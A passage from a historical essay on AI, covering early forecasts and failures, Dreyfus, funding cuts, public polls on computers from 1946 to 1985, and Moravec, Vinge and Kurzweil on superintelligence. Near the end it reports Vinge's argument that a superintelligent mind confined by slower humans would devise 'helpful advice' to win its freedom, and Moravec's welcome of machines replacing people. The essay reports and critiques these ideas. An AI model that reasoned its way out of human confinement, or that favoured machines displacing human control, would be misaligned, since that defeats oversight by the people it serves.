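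Some of the successes were less impressive than they looked. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal without drawing any extra lines. Because two sides are equal, the triangle matches its mirror image exactly, so the base angles must be equal too. W. R. Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. Dreyfus found that it went back to Pappus, around the year 300. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes by mechanical methods, without the human-like rules of thumb that Newell and Simon thought were the secret of intelligence.

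Harder problems showed how much those rules of thumb mattered. If a game offers about $b$ moves in each position, a program that looks $d$ moves ahead, counting both players' moves, has to examine roughly

$$b^d$$

positions. In chess $b$ is around 35. Four moves ahead means 1.5 million positions, and eight means more than two trillion. Researchers call this the combinatorial explosion. Checkers is more forgiving, because captures are compulsory and the pieces block each other, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. Human chess players examine fewer than a hundred positions before a move, but nobody could find rules that told a program which hundred to look at without sometimes throwing away the best move. In October 1960 Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

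Language and vision were difficult in a different way, because no set of rules gives a program everything relevant to the problem, as the rules of checkers or logic do. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave the example "The box was in the pen." A translator knows that this pen is an enclosure because boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but no dictionary or grammar contains that fact. According to Darrach, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to tell a machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch.

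Vision programs could learn to tell printed letters apart if a programmer supplied useful features to test, such as a crossbar or a closed loop, but few could find features of their own. The early successes therefore depended on people doing the hardest part of the work before the program started. Formal games needed less of this preparation because their rules were already written down.

### How typical were the optimists?

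Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers contain no view about how soon human-level machines would arrive. Researchers who thought such machines were far away may have seen no reason to say so. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that he expected remarkable advances from programming with rules of thumb over the next ten or twenty years. But he thought efficient machines for language and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer. As for what to do if machines got smarter than people and began to take over, he wrote that "this bridge is a long way in the future", if people ever had to cross it.

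John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, openly doubted McCarthy and Minsky at a 1961 panel. After Pierce described the limits of early programs, McCarthy told him that his general picture was almost completely false. When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked whether he would live that long.

Natale and Ballatore (2017) looked beyond the founders in *Imagining the thinking machine*, screening more than 1,800 articles published in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975 and reading about 200 closely. Writers often described machines in terms normally used for minds and brains, and treated current failures as problems that would soon be solved. One 1960 *New Scientist* article suggested that AI might help find a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be seen as an error in a control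 system.

Researchers wrote some of this material themselves, so journalists were not solely to blame for the exaggeration. The magazines also printed sceptics, even during the most hopeful years. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to hold it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore looked for recurring themes, so their study shows that hope and doubt appeared together, but not in what proportion.

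Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level machines. Thirty-four of those 95, or 36 percent, put the date 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Their other finding, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions, doesn't hold up. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of their spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of an argument or a model, which put Good and several others in both groups. They accepted the correction.

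The same data give some support to the idea that early forecasters were unusually hopeful. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that all six predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which was the median for the whole set. If early forecasters had been like later ones, each would have had about an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been

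$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64} \approx 1.6\%$$

But six published statements that people later found are not a fair sample of a profession. The computer scientists who answered Donald Michie's 1972 survey were noticeably less hopeful. Simon and Minsky were much more quotable than most of their colleagues, and probably more optimistic.

### Dreyfus's limits, and what happened to them

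Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher with little standing among computer scientists. According to Brey (2001), he was hired as a consultant at RAND, the research organization where Newell and Simon had an AI program, through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In his report, Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who got mercury out of what looked like dirt and then spent several hundred years failing to turn lead into gold.

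Dreyfus argued that people have three abilities that no digital computer could imitate:

1. *Fringe consciousness* is awareness of things one isn't attending to. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking each piece in turn.
2. People can tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental, and so see its structure before they work out the steps.
3. They also tolerate ambiguity. Whether a chess piece is "in danger" depends on who is ahead, what defends it and what other pieces are in danger. A program that tries to define the word completely goes round in a circle, while a person makes it only as precise as the moment requires.

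He concluded from this that computers would make further progress in simple formal work such as checkers and elementary logic, but could do only a small part of the work in chess, go and difficult proofs. He thought everyday language, riddles and the recognition of distorted shapes would have to wait for machines of "an entirely different sort".

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied to Dreyfus with a long list of alleged fallacies. He mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could hardly move fast enough to play ping-pong, which robot arms have since learned to do. He also accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none would work. This was a fair criticism of Dreyfus's general claim, but it didn't explain why the existing programs had stopped improving. Mac Hack, an MIT chess program,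 had beaten Dreyfus in 1967. The loss embarrassed him but didn't settle whether a computer could play like a master.

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, since later systems running on them have passed all of these limits. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional at go in 2016. IBM's Watson handled riddles and puns well enough to win the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2016, McCorduck notes, programs mislabeled less than 3 percent of images in a test, compared with about 5 percent for people. Programs now translate ordinary prose in context, and McCune's program found a proof that mathematicians had sought for about sixty years.

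Dreyfus was much closer to the truth about the methods of the 1960s. Muehlhauser thinks his criticisms of them were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a "digital computer", he meant one programmed in the style of that time. Computers became good at Go, vision and translation only when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand and trained neural networks on enormous numbers of examples. Chess fits his argument less well, because Deep Blue relied heavily on searching through positions, the kind of counting he thought could not be enough.

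### The money runs out

Machine translation lost its support first. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce, who had doubted Minsky's bets, reported that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". It also found that human translators were cheaper. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then canceled all funding for translation projects.

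In 1969 Minsky and Papert published mathematical proofs of what simple neural networks could not do, and funding for that kind of research fell to almost nothing. This was a serious loss, since neural networks later succeeded at several tasks that other methods had failed at.

The best-known attack came from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent British specialist in fluid dynamics with no background in AI. According to McCarthy's hostile *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked Lighthill to examine the field. The council published his findings with comments by other scientists in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973).

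Lighthill divided the subject into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system, and work on robots and general intelligence, which was supposed to connect the other two. He thought the first two were worthwhile but the third had failed. In his view, robots that combined hand, eye and common sense were entirely disappointing, chess programs played no better than amateurs, and general methods failed on problems of realistic size because of the combinatorial explosion. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he predicted that within 25 years automation would simply be engineering, the brain research would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and everyone would have abandoned the work on robots and general intelligence. The 25 years ended in 1998, the year after Deep Blue's victory. Robots and general intelligence are now central to the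 field, so the leading sceptic's forecast was wrong too.

The BBC broadcast a debate on the report under the title "The general purpose robot is a mirage", according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time, and many historians date the first AI winter from these decisions.

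Funding fell unevenly during the AI winter. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because money for practical applications kept coming. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, found MIT's AI laboratory growing explosively when he visited as a freshman in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be just simple demonstrations. Expectations fell more widely than funding did. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be and to avoid promising it.

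### Why loss of control came to seem remote

These failures made the argument that a machine far cleverer than people might escape their control less urgent, though they didn't refute it. Such a machine could take over within twenty years only if someone built it in that time, and after 1973 few specialists treated human-level AI as a realistic prospect for the next couple of decades. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual predictions of it between 1971 and 1992. Good himself had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine from 1978 to around 1994.

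Concern for their reputations probably also discouraged researchers from warning that machines might take over. To give such a warning, they had to claim that machines would soon be extremely capable. Claims like that had just embarrassed the field, so the warning could sound like more hype.

AI's failure to meet early predictions was a weaker reason to dismiss Wiener's concerns than Good's, because Wiener's applied to machines far short of general intelligence. But once discussions of control had come to focus on superhuman minds, the limits of robots like Shakey made it easy to stop worrying.

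Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried about machines that already existed. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. It understood nothing, but some people confided in it and some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. McCorduck saw a similar effect at Stanford in 1965, when a visiting Soviet computer scientist tried a program called Doctor. He knew he was typing to a computer, but when it asked about his family, he began to talk about his worries about his wife and children in front of embarrassed graduate students.

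In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished what computers can do from what people ought to let them do. He thought that human judgment comes from having a body and growing up among other people, so even a very intelligent machine would be alien to human concerns. In his view, a judge or therapist needs to understand the person affected by a decision, and no technical advance would make a machine a fit substitute. He also objected that institutions were already relying on programs so large and so often patched that nobody fully understood them, which left nobody clearly responsible for the results.

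McCarthy, who had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, called Weizenbaum's work "an unreasonable book". One serious objection to Weizenbaum's position is that if a machine sentenced people more fairly than judges do, refusing to use it would mean longer prison terms for some defendants, who might not care whether the judge had understood them. Weizenbaum could reply that a court owes the people it sentences more than fairness. Better programs can't settle this disagreement, and his argument didn't depend on predicting when they would arrive.

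## What the public thought of computers, 1946 to 1985

While specialists argued about how soon machines would think, most people had never seen a computer. They knew about computers mainly from newspapers, which had been calling them brains since 1946.

### The "electronic brain"

On 14 February 1946, engineers in Philadelphia showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic machine that the US Army had funded to calculate the paths of shells. Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the project, pushed a button and ENIAC added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then calculated the 30-second flight of a shell in 20 seconds, a job that took a person three days.

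*ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) examined how the press described the machine. Martin used 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from an archive of court documents, and looked almost entirely at headlines because many readers read nothing else. She sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that writers applied to ENIAC and found five recurring images: a brain, a robot, a human being, a calculator and a computer. Writers also described the machine as fast, intelligent, infallible and even conscious. One Philadelphia paper said it "Thinks Faster than Einstein", and others called it a wizard.

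Martin doesn't report how many headlines fell into each group, but she reprints 37 examples, and plain words are more common in them than her argument suggests. The largest group, with 11 examples, describes ENIAC as a calculator or computer, although a few of these also include a phrase like "Mechanical Einstein". The examples also express much more admiration than fear. The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein", but then praised its speed and its freedom from mistakes.

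Several scientists tried to correct the picture. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, told the *Baltimore Sun* that the machine freed people from long calculations but didn't replace original thinking. The British physicist Douglas Hartree tested ENIAC and wrote a sober account for *Nature*, which the London *Times* reported under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained, and the following week the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. This made no difference, and that same month a British government department announced its own computer as "a New Automatic Brain". Officials were thus helping journalists exaggerate, much as Natale and Ballatore found that researchers did with science magazines.

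Turing designed that British machine. A newspaper reported in November 1946 that he rejected any idea of it as a complete substitute for the human brain. Five years later he told BBC listeners to expect machines to take control. The two statements are compatible because the first was only about a particular machine, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken it to apply to machines in general.

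Martin believes that these headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. They probably had some influence, because few readers had any other information about computers. But nobody polled the public before and after the press conference, and articles that survive in the files of a lawsuit may not be typical of what people read. Someone who thought of computers as brains in 1963 could have got the idea from an advertisement or a cartoon.

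### The automation scare

When companies began to buy computers in the 1950s, people began to see the machines as rivals for office jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes cartoons and press releases that the historian Charles Yood found in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a furious boss tells an employee that he isn't paid to think, because the company has an electronic brain for that. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a television network installs a computer to help its researchers. The computer dismisses all of them, along with the head of the network and the engineer who installed it, who isn't on the payroll.

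Yood thinks the way companies introduced the machines made matters worse. Before buying a computer, they sent in efficiency experts to ask clerks what their work involved. Managers then promised that nobody would lose their job, but the clerks didn't believe them, having just given the experts the information needed to automate their work.

The industry now had to play down the image of the electronic brain, which had made its machines famous. It ran a large public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that computers would not destroy jobs. Business magazines gave similar reassurances. In 1964, Burck told *Fortune*'s readers that a computer "still must be told not merely what to do, but how", in minute detail.

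Early figures seemed to support the industry. In 1961 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 20 companies that had installed large computers. Of the 2,800 employees affected, nine (about 0.3 percent) had been laid off. Yood warns that this number is misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. A company could cut many jobs this way without laying anyone off.

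The social scientist Donald Michael thought much worse was coming. *Cybernation* (Michael, 1962), a report for a Californian research center, used the new word "cybernation" to cover both automatic equipment that does physical work and computers that make routine or complex decisions. Michael expected these machines to threaten middle managers as well as factory workers, and to leave untrained teenagers with little to do. He disagreed with optimists who saw this as just the latest stage of a familiar process. He wrote that employers would redesign buildings so that nobody had to lay bricks, rather than invent a mechanical bricklayer.

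Michael also explained why restraint would be difficult. A company that automates can undercut one that doesn't, so even reluctant employers have to follow. He thought competing countries probably faced the same pressure. The Soviet Union was already trying to automate as much of its economy as it could.

Michael's forecast was nearly as bold as Simon's. Within two decades, he wrote, machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as good as that expected of "most middle-level people". He then quoted Wiener's warning that operators might intervene too late. Michael's report dealt mostly with unemployment, leisure and the survival of democracy, but it also brought the argument about control to readers who had probably never read *Science*.

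In March 1964 a committee of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights. The committee argued that machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an income whether or not they worked. Mass unemployment did not follow, and Yood considers the fears of it largely unwarranted in hindsight.

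Other writers of the time also said that people were losing control, but rarely to an intelligent machine. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes the critic Lewis Mumford's idea of the "megamachine", a combination of technology and bureaucracy that even its own managers cannot control. Unlike Good's argument, Mumford's requires only an organization that nobody can steer, and many organizations in the 1960s could have fit that description. Mumford admired the astronaut John Glenn for insisting on flying his spacecraft by hand when the automatic controls began to fail. The microbiologist René Dubos wrote that in theory technology could not escape human control, but in practice it was following "an essentially independent course".

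Ordinary people seem to have been less gloomy than these intellectuals. *They Watch and Wonder* (La Porte and Metlay, 1973) reports a survey from the summer of 1972 that asked a random sample of 980 adults in California about five existing technologies. Sixty-four percent said automated factories had made life better, and 19 percent said worse. Household appliances had the highest rating, with 93 percent saying they had made life better. Even for atomic weapons, slightly more people said better (49 percent) than worse (46 percent). Poorer people were less satisfied, though. Across all five answers combined, 30 percent of those with incomes under $3,000 thought these technologies had made life worse on the whole, compared with 13 percent of those earning $20,000 or more.

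### Useful and awesome at once

Robert Lee conducted the earliest of the main surveys about computers, questioning a national sample of Americans in 1963, but he didn't publish the results until 1970. He gave people a list of statements and analyzed which answers tended to occur together. If people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with certain others, a researcher can treat those statements as signs of a single underlying attitude, or factor.

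Lee found two attitudes toward computers. Noble and O'Connor (1986), in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, summarize the first as seeing the computer as an instrument of human purposes and the second as seeing it as a relatively autonomous entity. People with the second attitude agreed that computers can think like human beings, that there is no limit to what computers can do, and that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people.

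People could consider computers useful and also find them awe-inspiring or unsettling, and the first attitude didn't help predict the second. A single question about whether people were for or against computers would have missed this.

Martin attributes the awe in Lee's results to newspaper headlines. But one of the statements in Lee's survey was that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". People who heard it were getting the newspapers' image of computers from the interviewer, and the wording may have produced some of the unease it was meant to measure.

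### Did people become less worried in the 1970s?

In 1971 *Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, surveyed the public. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) probably reports the same survey, and its title states the main result. One of the concerns was that computers "dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number"; 54 percent agreed and 40 percent disagreed.

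Four years later, a survey by the magazine *Creative Computing* produced a very different result. Of the adults who responded between February and July 1975, only 37 percent agreed that computers dehumanize society, and 50 percent disagreed (Ahl, 1976, *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*). The magazine called this "a rather positive shift in attitude".

The two groups were too different to show a shift in attitudes. Ahl's 843 respondents lived in the United States and Germany, which he called highly computerized nations. About a third of them had education or experience in computing, and he describes no random selection. He also seems to have confused his own figures. His text gives the share of young people and students as 36 percent, but the *Creative Computing* table of results lists 543 young people and 300 adults, which makes it 64 percent. The apparent shift therefore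 depends on 300 adults who happened to answer a computer magazine's questionnaire.

Chance can't explain a gap of 17 points, because the margin of error for a random sample of 300 is under six. It is worth checking whether computing experience could. Suppose the inexperienced two-thirds of adults agreed as often as the whole public had in 1971. The experienced third would then have to agree at a rate $x$ that brings the total to 37:

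$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 54+\tfrac{1}{3}x = 37 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 3$$

Only 3 percent of the experienced people would have agreed, which is hard to believe, so experience probably accounts for only part of the gap. The rest could reflect a real change, the German respondents, or the kind of person who fills in such a questionnaire without knowing much about computers. The survey can't separate these explanations.

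Its other comparisons with 1971 don't show that attitudes generally improved. Support for using computers to store credit ratings was 64 percent, down from 75. The share of adults who thought nobody could escape the influence of computers was almost unchanged, at 92 percent. The young respondents were more pessimistic than the adults on several questions. Forty percent of them expected computers to create as many jobs as they eliminated, compared with 62 percent of adults.

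### Privacy and being a number

By the end of the decade pollsters were asking more about personal information. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* (1980) reported a Louis Harris poll in which 60 percent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw computers as a threat to privacy, and 80 percent believed computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. That 80 percent must include many of the people who thought computers had improved life.

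People had practical reasons for this worry. *Latent Effects of Computer-Based Record Keeping*, a chapter of a 1973 report by advisers to the US government, republished by the privacy group EPIC, describes a national register of drivers who had lost their licenses. States sent in the names of new applicants, and the computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Staff reduced these to around 500 probable matches, but about a quarter of those were still wrong. Some 125 wrongly matched people a day might therefore have to prove that no state had taken away their license. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant.

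The same advisers thought that wrong bills and rigid forms contributed much to computers' reputation for inhumanity. They dismissed the more dramatic fear in a sentence, saying there was no evidence that anyone could build a computer capable of "taking over" anything it was not programmed to take over. Samuel had made the same argument to Wiener. It did not address the problem of a driver on the wrong list, which came from a computer doing roughly what its owners wanted.

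### How far the polls asked about control

The clearest early question about control comes from Canada. In June 1971 the Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), a study for the Canadian government, asked 1,030 people whether they agreed with a series of statements:

| Statement about computers | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| They will cause unemployment | 71 | 24 |
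| They make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 | 29 |
| They will make people think less | 55 | 38 |
| People are going too far in using them | 43 | 38 |
| They threaten our personal privacy | 37 | 48 |
| They will take over our personal lives | 28 | 60 |
| They can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 |

More than a quarter of Canadians agreed that computers would "take over", but the answers to other questions suggest that few people meant they feared losing control to machines. Only 14 percent thought computers could think as humans do, and just 7 percent considered them more intelligent than the average person. This was 25 years after the first headlines about electronic brains, so if the headlines had persuaded many Canadians that computers could think, most of them no longer believed it.

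The researchers also checked which answers went together, as Lee had. People who agreed that computers would take over personal lives also tended to agree that computers would cause unemployment, make people think less, turn individuals into numbers and threaten family life. The researchers named this group of statements "Depersonalization/Loss of Control". Statements about what computers could do, such as thinking like people or making some important decisions better, formed a separate group. Most people who feared a takeover probably meant that computers, and the organizations that owned them, would intrude further into daily life. If they had been imagining a superior machine that seized power, one would expect their fear to go with belief in the machine's abilities.

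They also saw the danger as being in the future. Half expected computers to change their children's lives greatly or entirely, while 11 percent expected that much change in their own lives. The most fearful group was pensioners, students, homemakers and unemployed people who expected children's lives to change a great deal and who either thought personal information was likely to leak or had no opinion about it.

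Wording affected the answers here too. In the Canadian survey, 37 percent agreed that computers threatened personal privacy, but 53 percent of the same people thought computers were likely to lead to violations of confidentiality. The Harris poll had a similar gap between the general threat and the specific misuse. The 37 percent in Canada and the slightly more than half in the United States therefore do not safely show that worry about privacy grew during the 1970s.

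An Australian survey also seemed to show rising concern. Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, reported unease about lost jobs, dehumanization and the control computers could have over people's lives, and suggested that attitudes might have changed since Lee's study. These fears accounted for the largest share of the differences between Morrison's respondents, whereas the "beneficial tool" attitude had done so in Lee's study.

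That is weak evidence of a change. Noble and O'Connor point out that Morrison's respondents were students at one university, the University of New England in New South Wales, while Lee had a national sample of Americans. The size of a factor also shows how much people differ, not how many are afraid. If every student had been equally afraid of losing work to computers, that fear would have explained none of the differences between them. And depersonalization and loss of control was already the largest factor in the Canadian survey in 1971, so Morrison's result may not have been new in the 1980s.

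Noble and O'Connor themselves questioned people at the same university in April 1984, through the library's new computer catalog. In the 271 usable sets of answers, distrust of computers was again the largest factor, yet almost 96 percent of respondents accepted the catalog. On average they rejected the statement that computers "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter", but they were more inclined to agree that computers could serve evil purposes in the wrong hands. Library users who volunteered to answer questions on a computer were not a representative sample of Australians, but they worried more about people than about machines, as Americans still did in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll.

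All of these people could have seen machines escape control at the cinema. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of its crew, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a defense computer takes over the world. In *WarGames* (1983), a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war because it is playing a game, which is close to Wiener's old example. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defense network tries to exterminate humanity. Audiences didn't need Good's explanation to understand the idea. Yet the year after *Colossus* came out, Canadians were two and a half times as likely to expect computers to cause unemployment as to expect computers to take over their personal lives.

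Jobs, privacy and impersonal treatment were also the topics researchers asked about most. None of the 17 statements in the *Creative Computing* questionnaire concerned machines that people could not stop, and the Canadian survey did not ask whether anyone could correct a computer that was doing harm. A Canadian respondent worried by Wiener's argument could have expressed that worry only by agreeing that computers would take over our personal lives.

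## Superintelligence as promise and as danger, 1983 to 2009

In January 1983, a few months before *WarGames* opened, *Omni* magazine printed a short piece by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach a "singularity", a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

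Most AI researchers had stopped making predictions like this. Over the next 25 years such predictions came mostly from enthusiasts, and the first organized warnings about superintelligence came from the same circle.

### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) on the falling price of computing. McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked ideas. Moravec disagreed because he had spent the early 1970s trying to make a computer see and had found it far too slow.

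He started from the retina, as Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, explains. Vision programs could already detect edges and motion, which is roughly what the retina's nerve cells do. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to do this as fast as the eye, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. The whole brain has far more neurons, so he multiplied by 10,000:

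$$10^{9}\times 10^{4}=10^{13}\ \text{calculations per second}$$

The computers in robot laboratories managed about a million, so they had to improve by a factor of ten million ($10^7$). Moravec reckoned that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold ($10^3$) every twenty years. At that rate the wait would be

$$20\times\frac{7}{3}\approx 47\ \text{years}$$

which, counted from the mid-1980s, ends in the early 2030s. Moravec's own date for a $10,000 machine with this power was about 2020 or 2030, according to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

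The method tolerates large errors. If matching the brain takes ten times more computing power than Moravec thought, the date moves by less than seven years. He later raised his estimate tenfold, after comparing the retina and the brain by volume instead of by number of neurons, but still arrived at about 2030 because computing prices had fallen faster than he expected. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, also checked his estimate against chess. By his measure, chess machines had reached the world champion's level with about a thirtieth of a brain's power, which would make sense if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison does little to support the estimate.

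His predicted dates had also moved later. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could provide enough computing power in about ten years. By the end of the decade he thought a weapons-laboratory effort could do it in about twenty, but neither project was funded.

The larger difficulty is that a fast computer still needs a program. Moravec thought robots would acquire abilities in roughly the order animals had. He expected them to be as capable as reptiles between 2000 and 2010, learn from reward and punishment in the following decade, rehearse tasks in an internal simulation in the 2020s and reason like people in the 2030s. He put perception and movement first because they had turned out to be much harder than reasoning. Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but roboticists could barely build a machine to find and move the pieces.

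Moravec expected people to lose control of the future to machines, and he welcomed it. He thought that after 2050 machines could replace people in every essential task. In a passage quoted at organism.earth, he described a future in which the human race "has been swept away by the tide of cultural change". He denied that this would be oblivion, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children and the heirs of its culture. He also thought people might keep the Earth as a nature preserve or move their minds into computers.

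Early readers took this calmly. In a letter to Moravec's publisher, filed under McCarthy's initials as *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), a referee recommended publication and asked Moravec to be franker about his wishful thinking on tiny computers. The referee corrected matrix multiplication and the spelling of von Neumann but did not object to the end of human rule. Leithauser (1989) was more troubled. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, he called the book a tonic but suggested that on the day man makes himself immortal, "he makes himself extinct", and faulted Moravec for neglecting the book's darker moral implications.

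### Vinge's doubts about confinement

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, used the same hardware trend to predict superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it might happen:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
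- Links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that enhancing people might be much easier than building a mind from scratch, and he had hoped it would also be safer. He ended up unsure. He reasoned that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person, because evolution has left people with a deadly competitive streak.

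Vinge accepted Good's argument for an intelligence explosion but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular machines, had proposed confining such a system and examining its results before using them. To argue that this would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have five years to plan in less than three minutes of the masters' time, and would sooner or later think of "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

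He also doubted that designers could rely on built-in rules like Asimov's. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted ones, which competition would favor. Laws against building superhuman machines would also fail, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that someone else would take it.

Vinge's argument about the locked house is weaker than it seems. It shows that a very fast mind could probably get out, but Vinge assumed that the mind would want to and, like Wiener in his argument about slaves, didn't explain where that wish would come from. The argument about competition doesn't have this gap, because it depends only on what companies and governments want. Donald Michael had used it about ordinary automation in 1962.

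Vinge considered that he might be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a few thought that single neurons might do far more computing than anyone had assumed. In that case, computers could be ten billion times weaker than the brain, and there might never be a Singularity. Despite his "rampant technological optimism", Vinge wrote that he would feel more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

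### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil gave these ideas their largest audience and their most optimistic form. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists his forecasts of translating telephones within ten years and brain implants for most people in the 2020s. In a passage quoted by the blog Future and Cosmos (2019), he also predicted that a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $4,000 by 2019. He estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations a second. The blog compares this with an Apple desktop computer that cost over $10,000 and did about 11 trillion, roughly 1/1,800 of his figure. Other machines offered more calculations per dollar, but not enough to close the gap.

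By 2005 he had a timetable. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind the second date. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy $10^{17}$ calculations a second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing:

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}}\times 10^{17}=10^{26}$$

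This is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. He dated the Singularity later, to the mid-2040s, when he expected $1,000 to buy $10^{26}$ calculations a second and each year's new computers to be a billion times more powerful than humanity.

AI Impacts asks why adding another humanity's worth of thinking every year would not already be a profound disruption. The 2045 date also depends on growth speeding up. A billionfold improvement takes thirty doublings, and Kurzweil said that price-performance was doubling about once a year. Fitting thirty doublings between the early 2030s and 2045 would require roughly twice that pace. Kurzweil did expect growth to accelerate, but relying on that makes 2045 much more speculative than his date for human-level AI.

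Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scanning. He thought it conservative to predict effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, which engineers could then copy. The neural networks behind most of AI's later advances did not need such a model, so his date for human-level AI could turn out about right even though he was wrong about the method.

Kurzweil worried about some dangers, engineered viruses in particular. But when the imaginary questioner in his summary of the book asks what will protect people from a pathological AI, he answers that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". When the questioner objects that this just moves the problem up a level, Kurzweil refers him to chapter 8. Kurzweil could be relaxed about the problem because he expected people to merge with their machines. Tiny robots in the bloodstream would extend the brain until, in the 2030s,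 most of a person's thinking was nonbiological, so there would be no separate race of machines to lose control to. Merging would protect people only if they kept up with machines that have no human part, and he gave little reason to think they would.

### Joy's alarm and the replies to it

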